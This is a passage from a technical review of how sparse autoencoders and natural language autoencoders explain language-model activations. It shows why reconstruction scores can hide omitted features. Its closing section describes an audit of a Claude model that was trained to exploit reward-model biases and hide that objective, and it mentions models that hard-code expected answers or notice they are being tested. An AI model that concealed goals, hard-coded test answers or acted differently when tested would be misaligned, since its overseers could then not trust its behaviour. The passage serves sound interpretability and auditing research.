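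Omitted features would make an SAE's error linearly predictable from the activation. If an SAE misses a feature that is perpendicular to all the others, the error is the activation's component along that feature's direction, which is a linear function of the activation. But noise already in the activation could also be linearly predictable, so we can't infer from linear predictability how much of the error consists of features that somebody would want to know about.

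### One direction with most of the variance

In the examples so far, the score changes at least a little when a feature is missing. In many models it hardly changes, because nearly all of the variance in the activations lies along one direction.

The cause is massive activations, extremely large values at a few positions in the list and at a few tokens, often the first token of a text. Early layers produce them, and they can depend very little on what the text says. They create attention sinks, which are tokens that attract attention from other tokens (attention is the operation by which the computation at one token uses information from earlier ones). Massive activations are so large that the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which activations vary most, largely reflects them. In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, PC1 accounts for 70% to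 99.9% of the variance.

Let $w$ be the share of the variance that lies along PC1. The unexplained fraction $U$, which is one minus the FVE, splits into two parts:

$$U=w\,U_{\text{PC1}}+(1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

An SAE reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, since little else affects the loss as much. Error along PC1 was less than 0.3% of the total error in these experiments. Dropping the first term gives

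$$\frac{U_{\text{rest}}}{U}\approx\frac{1}{1-w}$$

So if PC1 holds 90% of the variance, the unexplained fraction of the remaining variance is ten times the reported fraction. This approximation was within 0.2% of the measured ratio in every model they checked. The table shows some of their results for SAEs with 64 active directions, trained on five million tokens of Wikipedia text.

| Model | Variance along PC1 | Reported FVE | FVE outside PC1 | Factor by which the error is understated |
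|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 85.9% | 32 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.14% | 77.4% | 26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 74.5% | 31 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 67.0% | about 890 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 78.3% | 3.3 |

The SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B has the highest reported FVE of the five, and the one for Gemma-2-9B has the lowest. Outside PC1, Qwen's is the worst and Gemma's is second best. Only about 0.11% of the variance in Qwen's activations lies outside PC1, so recovering a feature that accounts for 1% of that remainder would raise the SAE's FVE by about 0.001 percentage points, which is too little to notice.

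The model uses PC1. When Delisle and Tan replaced the PC1 component of Qwen's activations with its average, next-token loss rose from 2.6 to 8.4 nats. But PC1 contains little information about the text. Classifiers they trained to recognize things like sentiment and news topic averaged 38% to 40% accuracy across four tasks on PC1 alone, depending on the model. With PC1 removed, the classifiers averaged 79% to 87%, practically the same as on the full activations. Squared error therefore mostly rewards reconstructing a component that the model needs but from which an auditor could learn almost nothing about a particular passage.

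### Why the top-ranked directions changed between runs

Delisle and Tan used a standard method to rank dictionary directions by behavioural importance instead of size. They set one direction's strength to zero, passed the altered reconstruction to the rest of the model and measured how much the next-token loss rose. Then they trained further SAEs on the same activations from different random starting points and checked whether the important directions reappeared. They counted a direction as shared if the other SAE contained one with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it.

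In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 directions ranked most important had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 directions chosen at random. Qwen-2.5-7B and three of the four Pythia models showed the same pattern. If the ranking picked out the directions the model uses, we would expect the top ones to recur more often than the rest.

The explanation is that TopK doesn't determine how an SAE should represent PC1. Suppose that an activation has a component of magnitude $a$ along a direction $v$. An SAE can record it with one dictionary direction that equals $v$. It can also use two directions that lean away from $v$ on opposite sides,

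$$d_\pm=\cos\theta\,v\pm\sin\theta\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $v$. If both have strength $a/(2\cos\theta)$, their sideways parts cancel and the sum is exactly $a v$. The reconstruction error is zero for every choice of $u$ and $\theta$, so two runs can arrive at quite different pairs.

Ablating one member of such a pair destroys the cancellation and leaves a squared error of $a^2/(4\cos^2\theta)$, whereas ablating both leaves $a^2$. When $\theta$ is 80 degrees, ablating one direction leaves about eight times the squared error of ablating both. Each direction then has a very large ablation score, although neither corresponds to anything in particular that the model represents.

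Real SAEs use dozens of directions in this way. Each model's dictionary had 38 to 106 directions that were partly aligned with PC1 and almost never recurred in another run. They made up about 1% of the active dictionary, but their share of the total ablation effect was 2 to 66 times as large. For the top 50 directions, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each contribution perpendicular to PC1, which left the reconstruction of PC1 intact. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, this reproduced 88% to 100% of the original effect, as one would expect if most of the damage came from broken cancellation.

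A large ablation effect can thus be an artefact of how the explainer divided up the activation. The choice of ablation is also part of the problem, because setting a strength to zero is a drastic change. When a direction's strengths were instead replaced with other values it normally takes when active, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 directions recurred, but still only 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's. In the two Gemma models, where PC1 holds the least variance, about 90% of the top directions recurred even under ordinary ablation.

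An L1 penalty largely prevents the instability, even though it also shrinks features. It favors representing PC1 with a single aligned direction, which needs a total strength of only $a$, over the tilted pair, which needs $a/\cos\theta$. When Delisle and Tan added a modest L1 penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2, the recurring fraction of the top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with less than a 1% change in reconstruction error or in the number of active directions. However, 73% of the top 50 were still partly aligned with PC1, so the ranking was reproducible but still did not reflect what the text is about.

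### Taking PC1 out before training

Their main remedy is to remove the PC1 component from every activation, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back to the reconstruction before passing it to the model. In the affected models, the share of top-50 directions that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Error outside PC1 fell in every model, by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by only 0.8–4.9% in the others. The damage from substituting the reconstruction into the model fell by 44% in Qwen and by 11% or less in the others.

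Some of the gain comes from freeing active directions to represent other things. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active directions in the standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen were partly aligned with PC1, which left about one for everything else.

For an SAE that already exists, an easier fix is to leave the PC1-aligned directions, at most 4% of the active dictionary, out of the ranking. In GPT-2, this reduced the average ablation effect of the top 50 directions from 0.097 to 0.013, so most of the original effect had come from directions that helped reconstruct PC1.

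The new ranking was also more useful for editing the model. Delisle and Tan changed five of the top 50 directions to try to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are". The success rate rose from 0% with the original ranking to 9.0% in GPT-2, 31.9% in Pythia-1.4B and 4.2% in Qwen-2.5-7B with the corrected one. It stayed at about 65% in Gemma-2-2B. These gains are modest, and other tests improved less. Classifiers that used 20 dictionary directions differed by less than a percentage point on average between the standard SAEs and those trained without PC1. Automatically written descriptions of the top directions became more accurate in GPT-2, Qwen and the Pythia models but less accurate in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Even the SAEs trained without PC1 left between 11% and 28% of the remaining variance unexplained.

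How much a score hides depends on the layer, the tokens and the scaling. In Pythia-1.4B's final layer, the first principal component (PC1) holds only 11% of the variance, and the top directions were stable from the start. Leaving out the first token reduces PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it stays at 99.7%. Among SAEs released by other groups, the error outside PC1 was typically within 5% of the reported error for Llama Scope and the first Gemma Scope, but it was about twice the reported error for Gemma Scope 2.

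Scaling also matters a great deal. OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs centre every activation and scale it to length one. With that scaling, the unexplained share of variance outside PC1 was 1.03 times the overall share, compared with 10.9 times for the same dictionary in the original units. The unit scaling in the NLA recipe also helps avoid the worst cases. But activations of equal length can still vary mostly along one direction, and the formula applies to any explainer. If an NLA had an FVE of 0.75 and perfectly reconstructed a dominant direction that held 40% of the variance, it would have explained only 58% of the rest.

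### Long activations and the choice of directions

Activation length affects which directions an SAE selects as well as how large its errors are. An ordinary SAE scores each dictionary direction by its inner product with the activation, which equals the activation's length times the cosine between them (for encoder directions of length one). A longer activation therefore scales up every score. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, argue that the model ignores this length, since many models normalize an activation before passing it to each component. In their experiment, swapping the directions of activations between random pairs of tokens changed the model's predictions 219 times as much, in KL divergence, as swapping the lengths.

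They replaced the inner product with a score that can depend on length to any degree:

$$s_i(x)=e^{b}\,\|x\|^{a}\cos(x,w_i)+c_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation after subtracting a learned offset, $w_i$ is the encoder's direction for dictionary entry $i$, and $b$ and $c_i$ are learned constants. With $a=1$ this is the ordinary inner product up to a constant factor, and with $a=0$ length has no effect. Training could have reached $a=1$, but $a$ settled at about 0.26 when all directions shared one value. When each direction had its own value, the average was about 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

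On Qwen3-8B, the ordinary and cosine-scored SAEs had almost the same FVE, about 0.77, and preserved the model's predictions equally well. A language model also described individual directions about equally well for both. They differed on a probing test, which measures how well the single best dictionary direction identifies a known category such as a text's language. Average accuracy over eight datasets was 66.7% for the ordinary SAE and 81.3% for the cosine-scored one.

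To find the source of the 14.6-point gap, Naihin and Stambler matched directions that were similar and active on the same tokens in both dictionaries, and found 8,661 matches. The ordinary SAE had another 55,789 directions without a counterpart, and 86% of the times these fired were on the longest quarter of the activation vectors. When both SAEs used only their matched directions, the gap shrank to 2 points. So most of the advantage came from features that the ordinary SAE had never learned, which its FVE did not show.

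On the longest quarter of activations alone, the ordinary SAE had an FVE of −184, and its reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the originals. The cosine-scored SAEs stayed between 0.25 and 0.33. An SAE that other researchers had trained had an FVE of −136 on its longest quarter, so the failure is probably not peculiar to one training run. The exact figures warrant some caution, though, because they are hard to reconcile with the good overall score. Naihin and Stambler say the overall score is good because variance within the longest quarter is small compared with the variance of all activations. But a reconstruction 9.5 times as long as the original has a squared error at least 72 times the activation's squared length. If that were typical of a quarter of all tokens, the overall FVE should be far below zero. The overall and per-quarter figures must rest on different samples or averaging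 methods, unless a detail of the calculation explains the gap.

Changing the loss helped much less than changing the score. Reweighting the ordinary SAE's loss so that activations of different lengths had the same influence on training closed only 1.9% to 6.8% of the probing gap. Long activations still inflated the scores, and the SAE still selected the same directions for the limited places in the code. An explainer can therefore neglect features because of how it selects them, even after its loss has been corrected.

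Cosine scoring relies on an activation's length carrying little information, which isn't always true. The ordinary SAE was 3.5 points better at recognizing sentiment. In deep layers of Pythia and Falcon models, which use a different kind of normalization, cosine scoring lost its advantage. The directions active on long activations may also encode something that the eight datasets don't test.

### Whitening, and what rescaling assumes

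Whitening rescales more aggressively than either of these methods. It rotates the axes to the principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation, so that all of them have the same variance. An error $e_i$ along an axis with variance $v_i$ then counts as

$$\frac{e_i^2}{v_i+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by nearly zero. In the terms of the previous section, whitening sets each axis's importance weight to roughly one over its variance.

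Saraswatula and Klindt tested whitening in *Data whitening improves sparse autoencoder learning* (2025). According to Delisle and Tan, it improved probing for both L1 and TopK SAEs but reduced reconstruction fidelity. Delisle and Tan found a similar pattern in their own test on Qwen-2.5-7B. Whitening lowered the error outside PC1 by 39.4%, compared with 37.6% for removing PC1, but raised the total error to 2.4 times that of the standard SAE. The model's next-token loss was still lower with the whitened SAE's reconstructions (2.46) than with the standard SAE's (2.50). In GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, the loss was slightly higher with whitening.

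Their test on Qwen is limited evidence about full whitening because they set $\epsilon$ to one ten-thousandth of PC1's variance. In Qwen the other 3,583 axes share about 0.11% of the total variance, so a typical one has a variance hundreds of times smaller than $\epsilon$. The procedure divides such axes by almost the same number, which leaves their relative sizes nearly unchanged. It mainly shrinks PC1, which would explain why the result is so close to removing PC1.

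Each kind of rescaling replaces the assumption that variance equals importance with a different one. Scaling activations to length one assumes that length doesn't matter, and removing PC1 assumes that one known direction can be handled separately. Whitening assumes that a change of one standard deviation matters equally along every axis, including axes that contain only noise.

For the previous section's invented activation, with its topic, tone and test features, the best 3-bit description for reconstruction left an importance-weighted error of 102. Whitening makes all three variances equal, so each feature gets one bit. The FVE falls from 0.86 to 0.75, but the importance-weighted error falls to 30 because the test feature now gets a description.

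Adding nine axes of pure noise, each with a variance of 0.01, changes nothing without whitening, because those axes receive no bits. With whitening, all twelve axes have equal variance, so each gets a quarter of a bit, and the importance-weighted error rises to about 85. With 23 or more noise axes, whitening does worse than no rescaling. A real activation has thousands of axes, and nobody knows how many of the low-variance ones contain only noise.

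A larger $\epsilon$ keeps the noise from growing, but only by leaving every low-variance axis small. A small feature with a large effect on the model's output would stay small too, because variance alone isn't enough to distinguish it from noise.

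## How a feature's size relates to its effect on behaviour

A small but important feature differs from noise in its effect on the rest of the model. Every layer after the one under study multiplies the activation by its own weights, which can amplify one direction and nearly cancel another.

### Sensitivity

Suppose that an activation $h$ changes to $h+\delta$. The change $\delta$ could be the error of a reconstruction, or the effect of subtracting one feature. The KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions before and after the change is zero when $\delta$ is zero, and it can never be negative. So $\delta=0$ is a minimum, the slope there is zero, and for small changes the first term that remains is quadratic:

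$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top G\,\delta$$

The sensitivity matrix $G$ has one row and one column for each number in the activation. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives it as $G=J^\top HJ$. The Jacobian $J$ describes how a small shift in the activation changes the model's final-layer state, and $H$ describes how the prediction responds to a shift in that state. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) shows that this product is the exact second derivative of the KL divergence at $\delta=0$. The curvature of the layers in between adds nothing at that point, because its term is multiplied by the slope of the KL divergence, which is zero there.

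Before a model outputs probabilities, it computes a score for each token, called a logit. According to *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026), the leading, quadratic term of the KL divergence is half the variance of the changes in the logits, with each token weighted by its current probability. If a change raises every logit by the same amount, the variance is zero and the prediction stays the same.

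Suppose an activation of length one contains a topic feature of magnitude 0.5 and a test feature of magnitude 0.1, at right angles. Let $G$ be 0.4 along the topic's direction and 40 along the test's, with no interaction between them. Removing the topic feature gives a KL divergence of $\tfrac12\times0.4\times0.25=0.05$, and removing the test feature gives $\tfrac12\times40\times0.01=0.2$. Removing the topic feature therefore adds 25 times as much squared error but causes only a quarter of the KL divergence. The two values of $G$ play the same role as the importance weights in the earlier three-feature example and have the same ratio of 100.

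Because features interact, the effect of removing one depends on which others are missing. If the entry of $G$ that links the two directions is −3 instead of zero, the KL divergence from removing both features is 0.1, less than from removing the test feature alone. An explanation that omits both would then preserve the prediction better than one that omits only the test feature.

### Where the approximation breaks down

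The formula holds for small changes, and removing a whole feature may not be a small change. Suppose only two next tokens are possible, and a change lowers the first token's logit by 3 and raises the second's by 3. If the model originally gave each token a probability of 50%, the formula gives a KL divergence of 4.5, while the true value is 2.3. If the model originally gave the first token 99%, the formula gives 0.18, while the true value is 1.55. The formula can therefore overestimate or underestimate the true KL divergence, as *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* notes.

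Sensitivity also depends on how certain the model is. For small changes, the same shift in logits has about 25 times less effect when the model is 99% sure of the next token than when it is undecided. A feature with the same magnitude can therefore appear unimportant in the middle of a stock phrase and important a few words later.

### How much sensitivity varies between directions

Wang and colleagues computed $G$ exactly for GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 numbers. The sensitivities along its principal axes fall more than a millionfold within the first few hundred axes. The effective rank, which is roughly the number of axes that hold most of the sensitivity, was between 2% and 17% of 768, depending on the layer. For Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, it was below 0.2% of 4,096 in the early and middle layers, or at most about eight axes. They used an approximation with only 50 axes for these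 two models, so the true number may be somewhat higher.

A 100-fold difference in sensitivity is small by comparison. But the axes of $G$ aren't necessarily features. Many of the insensitive directions may contain almost no information, since writing information there does little for a model's output if no later layer responds to it.

Their steering test found smaller differences. They pushed activations towards a different verb inflection, such as from "run" to "runs", along either the direction in which that inflection rises fastest or a direction corrected by $G$. For the same change in inflection, they compared how much each direction changed the predictions for unrelated words. In GPT-2 Small, the uncorrected direction changed those predictions 1.3 times as much at the median. At the early and middle layers of the larger models, the ratio was 1.8 in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 in Qwen3-8B. At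 about 75% of the depth of those two models, $G$ was less uneven and the corrected direction's advantage was no longer significant. The NLAs for Claude models use activations from about two thirds of the way through the network, so sensitivity may be less uneven there than in early layers. The test varied the direction of a change and did not compare strong features with weak ones.

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, tested size more directly. They added random vectors of various lengths to GPT-2's activations and measured the change in next-token loss. The length of the vector correlated only weakly with the change in loss, and the effect of a perturbation varied by up to three orders of magnitude with its direction. A linear estimate from the gradient of the loss predicted the change better, especially in later layers and for small perturbations. (Loss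 depends on which token actually comes next, so it can rise or fall with a small change. Its first-order term doesn't vanish as it does for KL divergence.)

This is good evidence that squared error is a poor guide to the effect of a single error. It is weaker evidence about how features rank, because the perturbations were random and, within each comparison, their lengths typically differed from the average by half. A wider range of lengths would probably have produced a stronger correlation.

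### SAE errors and random errors of equal size

If SAEs tended to omit features to which the model is sensitive, their errors would change the model's predictions more than other errors of the same size. Wes Gurnee tested this on GPT-2 Small in 2024, in an experiment also described in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He replaced each activation with its SAE reconstruction and measured the KL divergence between the original and new next-token predictions. For comparison, he replaced the activation with a random point at the same distance from the original. Both replacements have the same squared error, so they get the same reconstruction score.

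Across the layers, the SAE reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. For SAEs trained on the output of attention alone, the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.7. On many tokens the reconstruction did about as much damage as a random point, and on many others it did far more. Gurnee called the errors pathological and took them as a sign that SAEs might be missing important parts of what the model represents.

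However, the random comparison may have been too weak. A random direction in 768-dimensional space mostly points where real activations hardly vary, so later layers may respond to it very little. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment and confirmed the original gap. They then tested two better-matched kinds of error: the difference between two artificial activations drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, and the difference between two real activations from unrelated texts. At equal length, both changed the predictions about as much as the SAE errors did, although the match varied considerably from layer to layer. In layer 6, the match was close for SAEs with very different numbers of active directions.

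On this evidence, an SAE's error does not seem to fall on especially sensitive features more often than a typical error would. In the experiment, two errors of the same size could still differ severalfold in their effect. But the model responded more strongly along directions in which its activations vary a lot, as we would expect if size is a good guide to importance.

The reply also corrected a problem that matters for omissions. Earlier experiments had moved an activation towards another activation, which partly subtracts the original, and these moves changed the output more than moves of the same length without the subtraction. Lee and Heimersheim connect this with a finding by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic, who either set the strengths of SAE features in a four-layer model to zero or doubled them. Both edits change the activation by the same distance, but setting the strength to zero had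 a much greater effect.

The quadratic formula predicts equal effects for adding and subtracting a feature, because $\delta$ and $-\delta$ give the same value. So at least in that small model, removing a feature is often too large a change for the formula. Leaving a feature out of a reconstruction also subtracts it, so a sensitivity measure based on small or random additions may understate the effect of omitting it.

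Lindsey also compared the edits with other perturbations of equal size, including random ones. He calls the results preliminary but concludes that SAE directions are unusually effective at changing the model's output. SAEs learn those directions from reconstruction alone, so reconstruction finds directions that the model uses, though not necessarily all of them.

### Activation plateaus

Some changes to an activation have almost no effect until they reach a certain size. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) ran GPT-2 Small on ten-token passages, took the activation at the last token in an early layer, and rotated it in a random direction without changing its length. In the example they plot, the KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, then rose. They call this flat region around a real activation a plateau.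 When they started from an artificial activation with realistic mean and covariance, the output began to change immediately.

They suggest that plateaus come from error correction. If features are in superposition, each active feature causes slight false readings in the many features that overlap with it. A network that suppressed weak readings would prevent these errors from accumulating across layers. A random perturbation changes thousands of features slightly, so most of its effect would fall below the suppression threshold. They also warn that the explanation may be trivial, such as GPT-2 behaving oddly on activations that never occur in practice.

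Lee and Heimersheim saw a similar pattern in layer 6 of the same model, with a plateau followed by a steadier rise. *Characterizing stable regions* (2024) reports that stable regions appear to be much larger than the pieces of activation space on which a network's arithmetic is exactly linear.

If weak signals usually fall below a threshold, an explanation that omits weak features loses little that affects the model's behaviour. A reconstruction with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to the original activation is about 23 degrees away from it, well within the 40 degrees in the GPT-2 example. If the error pointed in a random direction, the model's output might hardly change.

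But a random perturbation is spread over many directions, while a feature lies along one. Rotating an activation of length one by 40 degrees moves it a distance of about 0.68. If this movement is spread evenly over 768 dimensions, the typical component along any one direction is about 0.025. A feature with a 1% share has a magnitude of 0.1, four times as much. This is a rough estimate, because the perturbations in the experiment were not spread quite evenly. The plateau shows that a small disturbance in every direction at once has little effect on the model, but not that a single feature of magnitude 0.1 would also have little effect.

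To settle this, somebody would have to vary the strength of one known feature and look for a threshold. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) lists the search for such thresholds as future work. In the same study, artificial activations built from SAE directions lacked the plateaus of real activations, even when they copied statistical and geometric properties of real ones. The sum of SAE directions was therefore missing something about real activations that affects the model's response.

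The sensitivity matrix can also underestimate a feature's effect when the activation is on a plateau. Within a plateau, $G$ is close to zero in most directions, so the formula predicts that removing almost any feature has little effect. The actual effect could be large if removing the feature moves the activation past the plateau's edge.

### Two features that a network needs equally

Nobody knows in advance how important each feature in a language model should be. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, avoided this problem by training small networks on tasks with a known answer. In one experiment, the input was a list of 32 zeros and ones, and the network had two outputs. The first had to report the value of one input, and the second had to report whether the sum of four others was odd. The remaining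 inputs were noise.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to output two features of its input, one easy and one hard. The trained network was perfectly accurate on both for inputs it had never seen. Both features play the same role in the last layer before the outputs, since each needs only a final linear classification. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer, and the hard one only about 5%. On a plot of the first two principal components, the activations formed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature.

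An explainer that mentioned only the easy feature would have an FVE above 0.5. Also mentioning the hard feature would raise the FVE by only about 0.05, although half of the network's task depends on it. The 2025 paper uses results like this to question a common assumption in neuroscience that the variance a signal explains is a good proxy for its importance.

The experiment also gives a rough idea of how much sensitivity can differ between features. If the network is about equally confident in both answers, the output must respond about ten times as strongly, per unit of squared length, along the hard feature's direction as along the other feature's. If the test feature in the earlier three-feature example has a weight of 10, the best 3-bit description for reconstruction removes 60% of the importance-weighted error, and the best possible description removes 78%. With a weight of 100, the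 figures were 15% and 88%. Reconstruction is therefore a mediocre guide to importance when sensitivity differs tenfold, and a much worse one when it differs a hundredfold.

Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, but that feature's variance kept growing long afterward, especially while performance on the hard task was improving. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. The rest of the gap seems to arise because a complicated feature can be computed in many ways. The network may store several partial results instead of only the final one, which spreads the variance over more directions. When they trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance from every pattern of the four relevant inputs, the gap disappeared.

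They found similar biases in transformers, the type of network that language models use. How common a feature was in the training data and where its answer came in the output sequence also affected how much of the variance in the activations it accounted for. But the biases depended on the architecture and the task, and sometimes reversed. These are small networks trained on artificial tasks, so the tenfold ratio may not carry over to a large language model. If the general pattern does, the features at risk of being neglected would include conclusions that take several steps to reach, such as that a request makes sense only if somebody is testing the model.

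In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". To answer "Mary", the model has to keep track of both names and which one is repeated. SAEs trained on activations from this task tended to learn only the larger of two attributes that the model needed, even when the two differed only slightly in magnitude. They called this feature occlusion and also reproduced it in toy models.

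### The case for using size as a guide

There are several reasons to expect large features to matter more on average. The first is that a feature's effect and the maximum reward for describing it both grow with the square of its magnitude: removing a feature with magnitude $s$ and sensitivity $g$ changes the prediction by about $\tfrac12 g s^2$, and the reward for describing it is at most $s^2$. If the shares of the features in an activation range over a factor of 1,000 but their sensitivities range over only a factor of 10, ranking by share will mostly agree with ranking by effect. The two rankings won't mostly agree if sensitivities vary more than shares do.

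Because of noise, it helps a model to write features strongly when later layers depend on them. A later layer can amplify a weak feature with large weights along its direction, but this also amplifies any interference along that direction. The signal becomes more reliable only if the feature is larger relative to the interference. This may also explain why a network with two outputs can store one of them weakly, since it has far fewer overlapping features than a language model.

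In experiments on GPT-2, too, directions along which activations vary have more effect than random ones of the same length. Olmo and colleagues also found that, from layer 3 onwards, the gradient of GPT-2's loss was larger along differences between real activations than along random directions, even random directions with a matching covariance. The result for matching covariance is less certain, because Lee and Heimersheim found little difference between real and covariance-matched perturbations once they had removed the subtraction problem. Heimersheim has also said that he is less confident in the earlier result that real directions are especially sensitive. But neither objection affects the comparison with purely random directions.

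A feature can also be large but unimportant. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found a direction in GPT-2 Small that an ordinary SAE represents faithfully, even though the direction has little effect on the output. The SAEs they trained partly on output effects left it out. They argue that an SAE with a limited dictionary may waste much of its capacity on such directions.

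So a feature's size is probably a fair guide to its effect on average, but a poor guide to whether a particular small feature matters. None of these experiments measured both size and effect across the features of a large model, so the strength of the overall relationship is unknown.

### Three meanings of importance

So far, "effect" has mostly meant effect on the next token, which is the easiest kind to measure and which the formula with $G$ describes for small changes. Braun and colleagues define a related property, calling a feature functionally important if it helps to explain the network's behaviour on the training distribution. That definition averages over ordinary text, so a feature that matters greatly in one passage out of a million would score low.

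A feature may also leave the next word unchanged and still determine a decision several paragraphs later, because attention passes it to later tokens. In a simple version of this, Gurnee's experiment replaced the activation at a single token. This changed the predictions for the next 16 tokens, and the gap between SAE errors and random errors persisted.

Measuring the effect on a whole response is harder, because a change in one word changes all the text that follows. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* approximates the KL divergence over an entire sequence by adding up quadratic terms for the individual tokens, evaluated on text that the unmodified model would have written. This can capture many small shifts, but not what happens after the response diverges from that text.

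An auditor may care about a feature even if removing it changes nothing in the passage at hand. Suppose a model is halfway through a long programming task. A feature for an open bracket might strongly affect the next token and nothing after it. A plan to hard-code the expected answers might have no effect on the next token but determine what the model writes fifty lines later. The model might also represent that the task is artificial, yet write the same code it would have written otherwise. An auditor would still want to know that, because it affects whether good behaviour on this task is evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

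Chris Olah and colleagues at Anthropic describe features as both "representations" of the input and "actions" on the output. Reconstruction error measures features only as representations, and the KL divergence measures them only as actions. An auditor may be interested in a representation that has not yet led to any action.

The three rankings can also conflict for large features. For example, the first principal component of Qwen-2.5-7B's activations matters for the next token but not to an auditor. Conversely, a feature for sarcasm might be small and have almost no effect on the next token, but change how a reader should interpret the entire response.

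NLA training mixes these meanings. The warm start favours features that help predict the next words, while reinforcement learning rewards features that make up a large share of the activation. Auditors use the resulting text to look for things that may matter only in the second or third sense.

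## What natural language autoencoders mention and omit

To learn what an NLA omits, researchers need activations whose content they already know. They either choose a property that the target model must have registered, such as the language of a passage, or deliberately put something into the model, such as a secret word. A second language model then tries to recover the property from the explanation, without the passage. When it fails, the explanation may have omitted the property, or the activation may never have contained it. Both cases produce the same low score, so most of this evidence needs some interpretation.

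### Explanations become more informative as reconstruction improves

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests of this kind for their NLAs of Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In one, a grader classifies a text from the explanation alone. In another, the grader picks out the passage's real continuation. A third uses a transcript of about 30 multiple-choice questions in which a symbol always marks the correct option or always marks a wrong one, and the explanation has to reveal which. Performance on the tests rose with FVE for all three models.

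Some gains were small. The NLA for Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86% on classification, so its explanations already contained nearly everything this test measures before the reconstruction reward had any influence on them. The researchers suggest that the remaining information may be absent from the activation, that the test may be noisy, or that even a perfect verbalizer would struggle to put the information into words. They also note that a language model given the whole passage would probably do well on all five tests, so they use the scores to compare NLAs and not to show that NLAs reveal something new.

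In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained NLAs with the same recipe for three open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. A judge model read only the explanations and answered twelve kinds of question about the source text, such as its topic, sentiment and tense, and whether it contained particular names. The judge was right 77.5% to 84.2% of the time, depending on the target model, and picked the true continuation out of ten candidates 96% to 98% of the time.

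A squared-error reward should favour broad properties such as topic, sentiment and language, so explanations could score well on these while neglecting small features. A stricter comparison in the same paper uses pairs of nearly identical passages, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". The judge has to say who lent the book, once with the right explanation and once with the explanation of the other passage. If the explanation only conveys that somebody lent a book, the judge does equally well in both cases. After the warm start, the judge typically assigned 1.8 to 3 times as much probability to the correct answer with the right explanation as with the wrong explanation. Within a few hundred training updates, the ratio had risen to between 3.3 and 11.

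The reward taught the verbalizers to include some details beyond the general subject. The gain may overstate this effect, because the ratio also grows if the wrong explanation becomes more misleading. Information about who lent the book may well take up a sizeable share of the activation at the end of such a short sentence.

### The audit of a model with a hidden objective

The best evidence that NLAs can reveal something important is an audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had given a hidden objective. Those researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which lists 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models (the models that score an AI system's answers during training). One is a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and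 to conceal that it was doing so.

An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could talk to this model and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, use an SAE or search the training data. To succeed, the agent had to establish not only the model's habits but also that the model knew they were documented flaws of reward models.

Agents with an NLA found this root cause without access to the training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help in any condition. The SAE had directions for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The researchers trained both tools on generic text at the same layer, and the SAE probably missed the idea because it was rare in that text. We can't tell from this whether the idea was also faint in the activations.

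Both halves of the NLA began as copies of the altered model, so the verbalizer's weights already contained the invented study. A slight cue in the activation may have been enough for the verbalizer to write a full description. That helps an auditor but makes it harder to tell how much information the activation contained.

The result also depended on the layer. The successful NLA read activations from just before the model's midpoint, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at the usual depth, two thirds of the way through, often mentioned particular biases but never reward models. The earlier research had not found the feature at later layers either, so the omission probably stems from the activations rather than the NLAs' training reward. An auditor with only a later-layer NLA would have seen the quirks but not the reason for them, and the FVE would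 not have shown that anything was missing.

Even at the right layer, the explanations did not become steadily more complete. Mentions of terms related to reward models generally increased over training, but they spiked around the midpoint, and the researchers could not explain why. NLAs also didn't help the agents find significantly more individual biases. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

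### A suspicion that the explanations missed

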